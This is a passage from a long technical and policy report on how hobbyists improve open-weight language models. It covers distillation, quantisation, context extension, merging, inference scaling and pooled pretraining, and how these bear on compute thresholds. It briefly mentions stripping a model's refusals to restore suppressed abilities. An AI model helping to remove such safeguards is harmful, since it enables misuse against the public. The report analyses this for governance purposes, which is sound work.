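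Early results were discouraging. In 2023, researchers trained small models on ChatGPT's answers and found that the models copied its confident style much better than its factual accuracy. In 2025, Wang and colleagues still cited the risk of shallow imitation as a reason to prefer reinforcement learning.

Training on long, worked-out reasoning has since given better results. Yue and colleagues examined a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. It solved more problems than its base model however many attempts each was given, unlike the models trained with reinforcement learning alone. More examples also help. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter distilled model, trained on 800,000 examples, scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, while s1, trained on 1,000 examples, scored 50.0%.

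The early finding still partly holds, because student models learn a teacher's methods more easily than its knowledge. Xu and colleagues at Weibo propose that reasoning a program can check compresses into a small model, while knowledge of many facts needs many parameters. VibeThinker-3B fits this pattern. It scored 94.3% on AIME 2026, above Gemini 3 Pro's 91.7%, but 70.2% on GPQA-Diamond, far below Gemini 3 Pro's 91.9%.

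### Measures against distillation in 2026

American AI companies regard large-scale distillation of their models as theft. According to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models in February 2026. Anthropic said that DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot used 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude.

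On 23 April the White House's science office issued a memorandum on the subject. Security Management reports that the office planned to share information about such campaigns with AI companies, help them coordinate and work with them on defences. The day before, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026), the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill would use export controls and sanctions against foreign offenders.

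Reactions differed mainly on how far to go. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the think tank IAPS, called for more government action and noted that distillation at scale still takes a lot of compute, so export controls on chips can limit it. In a follow-up, IAPS criticised the White House memorandum for not addressing access to chips. Just Security published a proposal to use existing legal powers in stages. The Center for Data Innovation worried that badly drafted rules could cover academic testing and other legitimate research.

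These measures target foreign companies and seem unlikely to stop a hobbyist. Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts is an average of fewer than 700 per account. A hobbyist who wanted 1,000 worked answers would look like an ordinary heavy user. Toner (2026) told the Senate that AI companies' efforts to detect and prevent misuse have had mixed success, and that stricter prevention makes their products harder to use. Hobbyists can also reuse published datasets, or use an open-weight model as the teacher, which no company can monitor.

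The measures could still affect hobbyists indirectly. Many of their best base models come from the Chinese companies accused of distillation. If those companies lost access to American models and fell further behind, hobbyists would have weaker models to start from.

### Where the gains stop

Nearly all the large gains are on tasks with answers that a program can check. Some skill carries over to related subjects. LIMO's training data was all mathematics, but its GPQA-Diamond score rose from 48.0% to 66.7%. Still, Morris and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to fields such as science or creative writing. In much of biology or chemistry, the only reliable check is an experiment, which is too slow and expensive to repeat for thousands of attempts. Removing a model's refusals, which restores abilities the developer has suppressed, needs no such check.

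A model's performance after fine-tuning depends heavily on the base model. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen models on the same 817 examples. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct then scored 57.1% on AIME 2024, while the older Qwen1.5-32B-Chat scored 10.0%. The two have the same architecture and number of parameters, but Alibaba had pretrained the newer one on better data, especially in mathematics and programming. Morris and colleagues found that Llama models needed updates to about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and that very small updates worked only on larger models.

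A better base model can also quickly outperform a modifier's fine-tuned model. Three months after s1 came out, Alibaba released Qwen3-32B, which is the same size and scores 81.4% on AIME 2024.

Good training data is scarcer than the small datasets suggest. A thousand examples are enough only if they are well chosen, which takes a large pool of candidates, strong models to judge them and people who know the subject. VibeThinker-3B needed separate checks for mathematics, programming and science, along with several rounds of filtering. The $12 estimate for s1's final training run excludes this kind of work.

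Evaluation is a problem too. On AIME one question is worth 3.3 points, so Tina's 20-point gain is six more correct answers. The choice of test settings can matter nearly as much as the training:

- Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 26.7% on AIME 2024 when Muennighoff and colleagues tested it and 16.5% when Ye and colleagues did.
- DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model has a score of 15.9% on GPQA-Diamond in Weibo's comparison and 31.8% in Wang and colleagues' tests.
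- In one of Morris and colleagues' experiments the untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 76% on GSM8K, and in another 88.2%. Training 13 parameters took it to about 91% or 92% in both, so the gain was either 15 points or under 4.
- The Open-RS project reported that accuracy on AMC23, another mathematics contest, rose from 63% to 80%. When Wang and colleagues retested its three models, the best scored 72.5%.

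A low starting score can also mean that the base model didn't answer in the expected format. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 16.4% on GPQA-Diamond, where random guessing among four options would score 25% on average. Part of VibeThinker-1.5B's 30-point gain on that test probably comes from learning to give a usable answer.

The pretraining data of some base models may have included the test questions. Xu and colleagues discuss a claim that this happened with Qwen2.5 and MATH-500, a widely used set of mathematics problems. They reply that their model also did well on contests from 2025, after its base model was released in September 2024. That answers the objection for their largest gains, but a hobbyist working on an unusual task rarely has a recent contest to test on and may have to write the test as well as the training data.

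## Improving a model without training it

Hobbyists can improve a model without new training examples by storing its weights in less memory, increasing how much text it can read at once, averaging its weights with another model's, or letting it work longer on each problem. Most of these methods use no training compute and the rest use very little, so they barely count toward a training-compute threshold.

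### Fitting a large model into less memory

Developers usually publish weights as 16-bit numbers, or two bytes each, so a model with 70 billion parameters takes 140 gigabytes, more than the combined memory of four RTX 5090s. At 4 bits per weight, the same model takes 35 gigabytes, slightly more than one card holds.

Quantisation saves this space by rounding. Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, describes the formats in llama.cpp, a free program for running models on ordinary computers. The simplest 4-bit format divides the weights into blocks of 32 and gives each block one scale, s. It stores each weight as a whole number q from −8 to 7, and the program recovers an approximate weight when the model runs:

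ŵ = s × q

If the scale is 0.1, a weight of 0.34 is stored as 3 and read back as 0.30. Storing the scales brings the total to about 4.5 bits per weight, or 39 gigabytes for the 70-billion-parameter model. Each extra bit roughly halves the distance between neighbouring values, which cuts the average squared error to about a quarter.

Academic groups worked out many of the methods, and volunteers made them easy to use at home. Meta's first LLaMA models, released in early 2023, came with software that required NVIDIA hardware. Willison (2026) recalls in *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI* that Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp in March 2023 to run the models on a MacBook at 4 bits. Gerganov wrote that it "was hacked in an evening" and that he had no idea whether it worked correctly. Willison ran the 7-billion-parameter model on his laptop one night and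 the 13-billion-parameter model the next morning.

Other volunteers improved the formats. In April 2023, *QX_4 quantization* (ikawrakow, 2023) proposed "super-blocks", which save space by quantising the scales as well as the weights. The K-quant formats that Kurt tested use the same idea. Later, ikawrakow designed another set of formats, described in *New quantization types IQ2_K, IQ3_K, IQ4_K, IQ5_K*, and tested them on the 70-billion-parameter Llama model because the largest version was too big for the contributor to run.

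llama.cpp is no longer entirely amateur. One contributor, a final-year student when the project appeared, went to work for Hugging Face in August 2024, and the project itself joined the company in February 2026. The contributor's post for Hugging Face (2026) mentions signing confidentiality agreements with AI developers so that llama.cpp can support new models when they launch.

### What rounding costs

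Kurt quantised one model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, in 13 ways and ran each version on five tests. The table gives a selection.

| Version | Size compared with 16-bit | Average of five tests | School maths (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 100% | 69.5% | 77.6% |
| 5-bit (Q5_0) | 35% | 69.9% | 79.1% |
| 4-bit (Q4_K_M) | 31% | 69.2% | 77.4% |
| Smallest 3-bit (Q3_K_S) | 23% | 65.5% | 68.3% |

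The 5-bit version's lead over the original is probably noise, as Kurt warns. The 4-bit version lost almost nothing and generated text nearly twice as fast on a server without a graphics card.

Reasoning models are a harder case because they write thousands of tokens before answering, and small errors can accumulate. But *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) found that storing only the weights at 4 bits reduced their accuracy by 1% or less. Losses grow quickly below 4 bits. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) reports that one 3-bit method cut accuracy on MATH-500 from 85.6% to 47.0% and made the reasoning 4.5 times longer, which cancels much of the saving. With another 3-bit method, accuracy fell only to 71.6%. Larger models lose less accuracy, while *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) found a large loss on contest mathematics in a 4-billion-parameter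 model even at 4 bits.

Ordinary tests may also miss changes in how a model behaves as an agent, using tools over many steps. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) cites experiments by Dong and colleagues in which 4-bit compression reduced performance by 1% to 3% on planning workflows and using tools, but by 10% to 15% on realistic applications. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that 4-bit coding agents can keep the same final score while solving problems by different routes and failing in different ways. A safety test of the 16-bit original is therefore an imperfect guide to how the version people run at home will behave.

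Some models are too large for hobbyist hardware even at the strongest compression. llama.cpp supports weights as small as 1.5 bits, but at that size the 2.78-trillion-parameter model mentioned earlier would still take about 520 gigabytes, which would require the memory of 17 RTX 5090s. People still publish extremely compressed copies of very large models. For example, the user qtum published *Kimi K3 GGUF*, a copy of Moonshot's Kimi K3 with instructions for connecting it to a coding agent.

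Some developers now quantise their own models before releasing them. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company kept most of the weights of its two open-weight models at about 4.25 bits during the later stages of training. The smaller model has 21 billion parameters and runs in 16 gigabytes of memory. Because most of its weights are already stored at low precision, a hobbyist would save little memory by quantising it again.

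### From forum posts to laboratories' models

A model can process only as much text as fits in its context window, which was 2,048 tokens for Meta's first LLaMA models. In 2023, independent developers found ways to extend this window with little compute.

The limit comes from how a model keeps track of word order. To decide how much an earlier token matters to the current one, the model compares two vectors, or lists of numbers. Rotary position embedding, a common method, first takes the numbers in each vector in pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the token's position:

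angle = m × 10,000^(−2d/D)

Here m is the token's position, d is the number of the pair, counting from zero, and D is the length of the vector. The pairs turn at different speeds, like the hands of a clock. When a vector has 128 numbers, the fastest pair completes a turn about every six tokens and the slowest about every 54,000. When a model is trained on passages of 4,096 tokens, the slowest pair makes less than a tenth of a turn. Longer text turns it to angles that did not occur in training, and the model's output becomes incoherent.

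In June 2023 a developer called kaiokendev posted a simple fix, which researchers at Meta had found independently. The fix divides every position by a constant, so that token 8,000 gets the angles of position 2,000. But this also slows the fast pairs, which the model needs to tell neighbouring words apart. *YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023) reports that models treated this way began to degrade once the window was about eight times its original length.

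Another developer, bloc97, then posted a method on Reddit that slows the fast pairs less than the slow ones. It changes the base, 10,000, instead of the positions, and the change took three lines of code. A third developer, emozilla, suggested increasing the stretch gradually as the text gets longer.

Bloc97 and emozilla are Bowen Peng and Jeffrey Quesnelle, the first two names on the YaRN paper. By then both were at the start-up Nous Research. Their final method treats each pair according to how many turns it makes within the original window. For Llama models, it doesn't change pairs that make more than 32 turns, fully stretches those that make less than one, and blends the two treatments for those in between. It also multiplies both vectors by 0.1 ln(s) + 1, where s is the length of the new window divided by that of the original.

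YaRN needs only a little training. Peng and colleagues used about 2.5 billion tokens of text to extend Llama 2's context window from 4,096 to 131,072 tokens. For the 7-billion-parameter version, that comes to roughly 2 × 10^20 FLOP, including the computation needed to compare tokens across long passages. One gaming card could do that much arithmetic in under a month, but it doesn't have enough memory to run the training.

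Laboratories adopted the ideas almost immediately. Peng and colleagues note that Meta's Code Llama used bloc97's method and Alibaba's Qwen 7B used emozilla's. According to *Thus Spake Long-Context Large Language Model* (2025), DeepSeek used YaRN in its models from V2 to R1. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists the same cut-offs of 1 and 32 turns and the same formula, 0.1 ln(s) + 1.

OpenAI used YaRN to give gpt-oss a context window of 131,072 tokens. The model also has an adjustment to attention similar to one Evan Miller proposed in a 2023 web post. *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) notes that the developers of Olmo 3 built YaRN in during pretraining.

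Volunteers were just as quick. Within a week of the YaRN paper's release, cebtenzzre (2023) switched *llama*, a proposed change to llama.cpp, from bloc97's earlier method to YaRN.

A longer context window doesn't guarantee that the model uses all of it well. DeepSeek reported good results on a "needle in a haystack" test, in which a model has to find one planted fact, but this is much easier than reasoning about a whole document. On home computers, memory is often the tighter limit.

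### Averaging models

Merging combines models that other people have already trained. The simplest method averages each pair of corresponding weights:

W = αA + (1 − α)B

A is a weight from one model, B is the same weight in the other, and α sets how much each contributes. An ordinary computer can combine the two models in minutes.

Merging two models by averaging their weights works only if the models are closely related. Two fine-tuned versions of one base model usually have weights close to the base model's, so their average often works too and may combine some of their skills. Models pretrained separately can store similar skills in entirely different weights, so averaging them mixes unrelated numbers and generally produces nonsense.

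Researchers averaged models before hobbyists did. In 2022 Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues showed that averaging several fine-tuned image classifiers could produce a model that beat the best of them. Charles Goddard's free program mergekit later let people merge language models by writing a short settings file.

In early 2024, merged models held many of the top places on Hugging Face's public leaderboard, but part of their apparent advantage came from overfitting to the tests. A merge can score higher because one of its parent models saw test questions in training. Merging also takes so little compute that one person can make a hundred merges and publish only the one that scores highest. Suppose all hundred have a true accuracy of 70% and take a test of 1,000 questions. Chance would typically move each score by about 1.4 points, and the highest of a hundred independent scores would on average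 be about 3.6 points too high. The effect is smaller for real merges because they share parents and make many of the same mistakes, but a fair comparison still needs questions that weren't used to choose the winner.

### Spending more computation on each answer

The other techniques change how people use a model without changing its weights. The simplest is repeated sampling, in which the model makes many attempts at a problem, as in the pass@k tests. A person or program still has to recognise the right answer, so this works best for code and mathematics, where answers are easier to check.

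A model can also reason for longer before it answers. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to work at three levels of effort, which the user chooses with a few words in the instructions. At the highest level, the smaller gpt-oss model wrote an average of more than 20,000 tokens per AIME problem.

Tools also help. A scaffold, the software around a model, can run code the model writes or fetch a web page it specifies, add the result to the text and let the model continue. This repeats until the model gives a final answer. The table shows results for the 21-billion-parameter gpt-oss.

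| Test | Low effort | Medium | High | High, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 37.1% | 72.1% | 91.7% | 98.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 56.8% | 66.0% | 71.5% | 74.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, very hard questions in many subjects | 4.2% | 7.0% | 10.9% | 17.3% |

These gains are large and required no additional training by the user, though OpenAI had trained the model to use both the extra time and the tools. They are also uneven. On a simulated airline customer-service task, raising the effort from medium to high lowered the score from 42.6% to 38.0%.

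### Scaffolds built by individuals

The ARC Prize is a contest based on visual puzzles that are easy for most people and hard for models. In September 2025 Jeremy Berman and Eric Pang, entering separately, each built a scaffold around Grok 4, a closed model from xAI. On the second version of the test, Grok 4 alone had solved about 16% of the puzzles at roughly $2 each. Berman's scaffold had the model write instructions for solving a puzzle, test them on the examples and revise the best ones. It solved about 29% at $30 a puzzle. Pang's scaffold kept a library of programs that had helped with earlier puzzles, and solved 26% at about $4 a puzzle.

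Both had beaten the company's own result without training a model. But Berman works in AI professionally, so his entry is weak evidence about amateurs. The lead was also short. Two months later, Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved about 31% for less than $1 a puzzle, without a custom scaffold.

OpenClaw reached far more people. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer who had already founded a successful software company, started it as a weekend project in November 2025. It took off in January 2026, and he joined OpenAI the next month. OpenClaw connects a model to a user's files, browser and messaging accounts, keeps notes between sessions and carries out instructions sent by chat. It let existing models do things that a chat window doesn't allow, but its popularity doesn't measure how much it improved them at any given task.

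Scaffolds work less smoothly with models that people run at home. Gerganov, quoted by Willison (2026), blames a long chain of fragile components written by different people. A fault in any of them can make the model look worse than it is. A company that supplies both the model and the agent can test them together.

### How much training the extra inference replaces

If inference can make up for training, a model below a legal threshold can perform like one above it. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate the rate of exchange:

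- For most tasks, using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute can replace about 100 times more training compute. Gains usually level off after that.
- For mathematics and programming, using 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times more training compute.

The starting point is a model with the most efficient balance of size and training data, used without extra inference. With extra inference, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could perform like one trained with 10^26, which is well above the EU's systemic-risk threshold. In the paper's example, inference rises from 10^11 to 10^15 FLOP, which the paper counts as three factors of ten, although it is four.

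Pistillo and Villalobos say that such estimates come from experiments that weren't designed to measure savings in compute. The rates also rest largely on a 2023 analysis, done before reasoning models became common. A model like gpt-oss already writes thousands of tokens of reasoning, so its users probably get part of the gain without adding any techniques of their own.

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, uses a similar rule of thumb. Each tenfold increase in inference is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pretraining:

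log₁₀(effective compute) = log₁₀(C) + 0.7 log₁₀(k)

Here C is the pretraining compute and k is how many times more inference the user runs. With C = 10^24 and k = 10,000, the result is 24 + 2.8 = 26.8, or about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above both the California and EU thresholds.

Ord argues that thresholds were meant to separate dangerous models from harmless ones, and that this no longer works if a model's power depends on how much compute someone uses to run it. Counting inference compute toward the total wouldn't solve the problem, because the same weights would fall above the threshold for one user and below it for another.

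He accepts that many techniques eventually stop benefiting from further inference, but that point moves as methods improve. OpenAI's o3 kept improving on ARC puzzles with up to 10,000 times the compute of the company's smallest reasoning model.

Ansari goes further and calls the idea that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier". The ARC entries support a weaker claim, that extra inference makes training compute a worse measure of what a model can do, though still a relevant one. Scaffolds raised Grok 4's score a lot, but a better model soon scored higher for less money.

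### Who can afford it

Ord doesn't expect extra inference to help people who download open weights. Unlike pretraining, inference costs the user money every time they run the model, so a model that needs a lot of it is less attractive to download and less dangerous in the hands of malicious users. Heavy use of inference also favours rich users. OpenAI was already charging ten times as much for access to the version that used the most inference.

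Based on these calculations, this seems only partly true of hobbyists. A model trained efficiently with 10^24 FLOP uses about 10^11 FLOP per token, so a 1,000-token answer takes about 10^14 FLOP. The table uses the card speed and rental prices given earlier.

| Inference compared with one plain answer | FLOP | Time on one gaming card | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 10^14 | 1 second | Under 1 cent |
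| 1,000 times | 10^17 | 17 minutes | 7 cents |
| 1,000,000 times | 10^20 | 12 days | $70 |

Real costs would be several times higher, because chips are less efficient at generating text than at training, and a model of this size doesn't fit on one chip. Even so, a hobbyist could afford the largest multiplier for one important question. Offering it to the public would be expensive, since a million such answers would cost at least $70 million. Cost is therefore mainly an obstacle for people who need many answers, and someone planning serious harm might need only a few.

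Small models need even less compute. The smaller gpt-oss model uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters for each token, so 20,000 tokens of reasoning take about 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP, close to the first row of the table. With that much reasoning, it scored 92.1% on AIME 2024, 12 points above DeepSeek-R1, which has more than 30 times as many parameters.

A developer can also pay for heavy inference once and train a model on the results. Ord describes how DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero improved at the board game Go this way. The program searched thousands of possible continuations before each move, and its developers then trained the network to predict the outcome of the search without searching. If a developer does this with a language model and publishes the weights, hobbyists get much of the benefit without paying for the heavy inference.

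Ord's expectation holds better for problems that need wide knowledge. Even with high reasoning effort and tools, the same small model correctly answered only 17.3% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam. More attempts help little if the user can't tell which answer is right.

### Why a good trick seldom closes the gap

Hobbyists improve on one another's work quickly because they publish it, but laboratories can read it too. DeepSeek trained on about 126 billion tokens when it applied YaRN, 50 times as many as Peng and colleagues had used. Large developers also adopted Muon, a training method from independent researchers.

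Suppose a trick improves any model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would. A hobbyist's 10^24 FLOP model then performs like one trained with 5 × 10^24, and a laboratory's 10^26 FLOP model like one trained with 5 × 10^26. The laboratory still has 100 times the effective compute. If the trick works better with more data or more chips, the laboratory's lead grows. Companies can hire the people as well as use their ideas, as they did with Steinberger and llama.cpp's contributors.

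Hobbyists make progress mainly through techniques that laboratories have little use for. A company with a data centre has much less need to fit a model onto a gaming card, and few companies want to remove their own models' refusals.

Safety depends on how capable a model is, as well as on the gap between it and the frontier. If a dangerous task requires a fixed level of ability, a technique that improves every model equally can bring a hobbyist's model up to that level without narrowing the gap.

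## Training models from scratch on small or pooled hardware

Fine-tuning, merging and scaffolds all start from weights that someone else has published. If companies stopped publishing them, hobbyists could get a better base model only by pretraining one. Volunteers have done this with borrowed chips and, more recently, by pooling their own over the internet. Others have worked on making small training runs cheaper, and large companies have adopted one of their methods.

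### Volunteers with borrowed chips

EleutherAI started in July 2020 as a group of volunteers on Discord who wanted to build an open equivalent of GPT-3. OpenAI had recently announced that model, which had 175 billion parameters, and kept its weights private. The volunteers first assembled the Pile, a training dataset of about 800 gigabytes from 22 sources, and could easily divide this work by source.

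The training itself needed a cluster of fast chips, which the volunteers didn't have. In June 2021 EleutherAI released GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. It took about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train, on chips that Google lent through a free programme for researchers. GPT-NeoX-20B followed in February 2022. It took nearly 6 × 10^22 FLOP, about a fifth of GPT-3's compute, on 96 data-centre GPUs from the cloud company CoreWeave. EleutherAI never trained a model as large as GPT-3, and in 2023 it became a non-profit with paid staff.

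The volunteers had the necessary skills, but the size of their models depended on how much computing power donors would lend them. Training runs that use as much computation as GPT-J's have since become possible on consumer hardware. In 2026, a cluster of gaming cards trained Puro-2B using slightly more computation than GPT-J had needed.

### A contest to train a small model quickly

In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, published code that reproduced the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Training its 124 million parameters took 45 minutes on eight H100 chips. Keller Jordan turned this into a public contest, the NanoGPT speedrun. Contestants may change the training code as they like, but the model must reach a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text. Each record's code is public, so the next contestant can start from it.

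| Date | Record |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes |
| January 2025 | About 3 minutes |
| Autumn 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds |
| March 2026 | 1 minute 26 seconds |
| June 2026 | 1 minute 17 seconds |

The 2025 figures come from a contestant's post, *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. The last figure is from Wang (2026), who credits it to an AI system built by the company Recursive.

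The contest makes pretraining experiments much cheaper than usual. At the rental price used earlier, 86 seconds on eight H100s costs about 34 cents, plus the cost of set-up time and repeat runs. A run that long uses at most 7 × 10^17 FLOP, assuming the chips run at peak speed, which one gaming card could perform in about two hours.

METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, counted 77 NanoGPT speedrun records by 36 contributors up to March 2026. At least some of the contributors were hobbyists. In the discussion of *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, one contributor who had spent six months looking at language models in their free time claims most of the 20% gain and calls the ideas "pretty surface level".

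METR's analysis supports that modest description. METR sorted the records by originality, with help from an AI model. Ideas taken directly from published papers and software made training 6.7 times faster. Switching to a newly released software library, for example, gave a 30% speedup. Adaptations of existing ideas made training another 3 times faster, and inventions another 1.6 times. Multiplied together, these factors roughly equal the total speedup of 31 times. But a third of the records after the first 20 used new ideas, so contestants did more than catch up with the research literature.

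A training run can get faster by using less compute or by doing the same arithmetic more quickly with better software. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimated the FLOP behind each record and found that most of the speedup came from using fewer FLOP. This matters for compute thresholds because it means people outside the large laboratories can find ways to reach the same loss with less training compute. However, METR warns that tricks that help a model with 124 million parameters may do nothing for one with 100 billion.

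The format has spread to other kinds of model. In *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining*, contestants train a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The record time fell from 74 minutes to 55 seconds on a single chip.

### Muon

The contest's most important invention was Muon, which Jordan and his collaborators introduced in the third record. Muon is an optimiser, the part of the training program that turns gradients into changes to the weights.

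The usual optimiser, AdamW, scales the change to each weight separately. Muon treats each weight matrix as a whole. It keeps a running average M of the matrix's recent gradients, which mathematicians can split into three parts:

M = UΣVᵀ

U and V describe a set of directions in which the matrix could change, and Σ says how strongly the gradients favour each one. Muon sets all those strengths to 1 and changes the weights in proportion to

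O = UVᵀ

Suppose the gradients have strength 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another. An update proportional to M would move the weights 100 times further in the first direction, so the model would learn very little from the second. Muon moves the weights equally far in both. Calculating U and V exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates O with a few matrix multiplications, which GPUs do very quickly.

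According to METR, the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai used Muon to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Kimi K2 took more than 100,000 times as much compute as any run in the contest, so at least this idea still worked at a much larger scale.

As with YaRN, a large developer could make more use of the idea than hobbyists, who benefit from it mainly by downloading Moonshot's model.

### GPT-2 for the price of a dinner

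Karpathy's later project, nanochat, is a compact program for training a small chat model from scratch. Willison (2026) quoted him on 31 January as saying that it could beat the full-size GPT-2 on a combination of 22 tests after 3.04 hours on eight H100s, for about $73. OpenAI's original GPT-2 training run in 2019 cost about $43,000. Many of nanochat's improvements came from the speedrun.

Nanochat documentation hosted on Mintlify puts the total compute for such a run at 4.3 × 10^19 FLOP. One gaming card would take about five days to do that much computation.

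In March 2026 Karpathy let an AI agent take over some of the tuning, in a project called autoresearch. The agent edits one file to improve one score, with a fixed time limit for each experiment (Fortune, 2026). Critics quoted in Fortune questioned how new this was. According to gu-log's blog post *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), the agent tried about 700 changes to a small model in two days and kept about 20. The changes it kept also worked on a larger model, cutting the time to reach GPT-2's level from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

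*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), by the start-up Prime Intellect, describes a larger experiment in which agents had less help. Two coding agents, based on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, worked on a version of the speedrun in which they could change little except the optimiser and its settings. The aim was to reach the target loss in as few training steps as possible. After about 10,000 runs, the better agent needed 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry.

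The agents were good at testing settings and combining other people's methods, but when Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, they failed to improve on the baseline. Staff also intervened about 100 times, partly because one agent kept stopping to ask for instructions. These were spring 2026 models, so the results are weak evidence of what later models can do.

The experiment used about 14,000 hours on H200 chips, which would cost at least $25,000 even at the rental price of the slower H100, a lot for a 2% improvement. Agents save a hobbyist's time but don't eliminate the cost of running experiments.

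This work has made it much cheaper to train a model of 2019 quality, but people who want a capable model are still far better off downloading one than training their own.

### Why pretraining needs fast connections

A more ambitious approach is to pool many people's chips for one large run. The main difficulty is communication.

In the simplest arrangement, called data parallelism, every machine holds a copy of the model and works on different text. Each machine calculates a change to the weights, and the machines average these changes before the next step so that the copies stay identical. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* explains that chips in a data centre exchange updates several times a second.

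The time needed for one exchange is roughly

t = 2Nb / B

Here N is the number of parameters, b the number of bits used for each, and B the speed of the connection in bits per second. The factor of two covers sending the changes and receiving the average.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates the communication time needed to train a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. At 32 bits per parameter and a typical home upload speed of 60 million bits per second, each exchange takes about eight days. The training run needs around 235,000 exchanges, which would take more than 5,000 years.

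Memory is a second obstacle, because a model this large doesn't fit on a gaming graphics card. Volunteers' computers also vary in speed and disconnect without warning. In an ordinary training program, every machine waits for the slowest, and the run stops if one disconnects.

### Training over slow connections

The most direct remedy is to exchange updates less often. In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, in which each machine trains alone for up to 500 steps before the machines compare results. If θ is the shared set of weights at the start of a round and θ_r is what machine r ends up with, the new shared weights are

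θ_new = θ − α × average(θ − θ_r)

When α = 1, this is the average of all the machines' weights. DiLoCo uses a slightly more complex rule. Exchanging updates every 500 steps instead of after every step cuts the traffic by a factor of 500.

Synchronising only once per round also makes training less efficient, because the machines work from different weights for most of the round. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one machine to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the compute. If every further eightfold increase has the same effect, a run on 10,000 machines would need about six times as much compute as a data centre to produce an equally good model. A pooled run of 10^25 FLOP would then be equivalent to a data-centre run of about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

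Compression reduces the size of each exchange. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, divided the changes into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest from each block. Each number took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block took 64 × 14 = 896 bits instead of 4,096 × 32 = 131,072, about 146 times fewer. Each machine kept what it didn't send and added most of it to the next round's changes, so small changes in a consistent direction added up until they were sent.

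Splitting the model across machines solves the memory problem, because each machine needs room for only part of it. One machine holds the first few layers, another holds the next few, and so on. Each machine passes its results to the next and sends corrections back to the one before. These intermediate results are large. For the 8.6-billion-parameter model described below, one passage of text produces 671 million bits at each handover, which would take more than three seconds to send over a good home connection.

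The start-up Pluralis cut this about a hundredfold by designing the model so that about 51 numbers per token, instead of 5,120, can describe everything the layers add to the intermediate results. The receiving machine can rebuild the full results exactly from those numbers. Larger models also give each machine more time to send its results, because doubling the width of the layers doubles the traffic but quadruples the computation.

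### Pluralis-8B

*AGORA* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the most relevant test for hobbyists. From 14 May to 23 June 2026, Pluralis trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens, with help from 330 machines that outsiders connected over the internet. Anyone with suitable hardware could apply to join.

Seven groups of machines each held one part of the model. Machines in the same group trained on different text, and every 20 steps they averaged 5% of their weights in the background, covering every weight once every 400 steps. A new machine spent 400 steps catching up and then ran 100 practice steps before its work counted. Over the 40 days, machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. When many left at once, the model's loss rose briefly and then recovered.

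The run processed 63% as many tokens as an H100 cluster would have for the same theoretical computing power. Its loss stayed close to that of a data-centre run that used the same compression but lasted less than half as long. The comparison therefore tests whether unreliable volunteers harmed the training, but not how much harm the compression did. A smaller experiment with a 1-billion-parameter model showed no visible harm from compression.

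Pluralis supplied some of the computing power itself. It ran every machine that held the first and last parts of the model, and four machines in each of the other five groups. The machines holding the first and last parts had about 30% of the pooled computing power. Pluralis also controlled admission and let in only about 60 outside machines at a time.

Those machines weren't typical home computers either. Each needed a graphics card with at least 24 gigabytes of memory, 80 gigabytes of main memory and a fast connection. RTX 4090s and 5090s made up 55% of them, but the median machine had 504 gigabytes of main memory, far more than games need. Many were probably workstations or rented servers. Avraham and colleagues thank 176 operators, many of whom they don't know personally, so there is no way to tell how many were hobbyists.

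The run took about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP by the 6ND rule (6 × (8.6 × 10^9) × (500 × 10^9)). Pluralis measured slightly more, 3.1 × 10^22. Either figure is about half of what GPT-NeoX-20B needed in 2022, and unlike that project, this one did not rely on a borrowed data centre.

### Covenant-72B and the INTELLECT models

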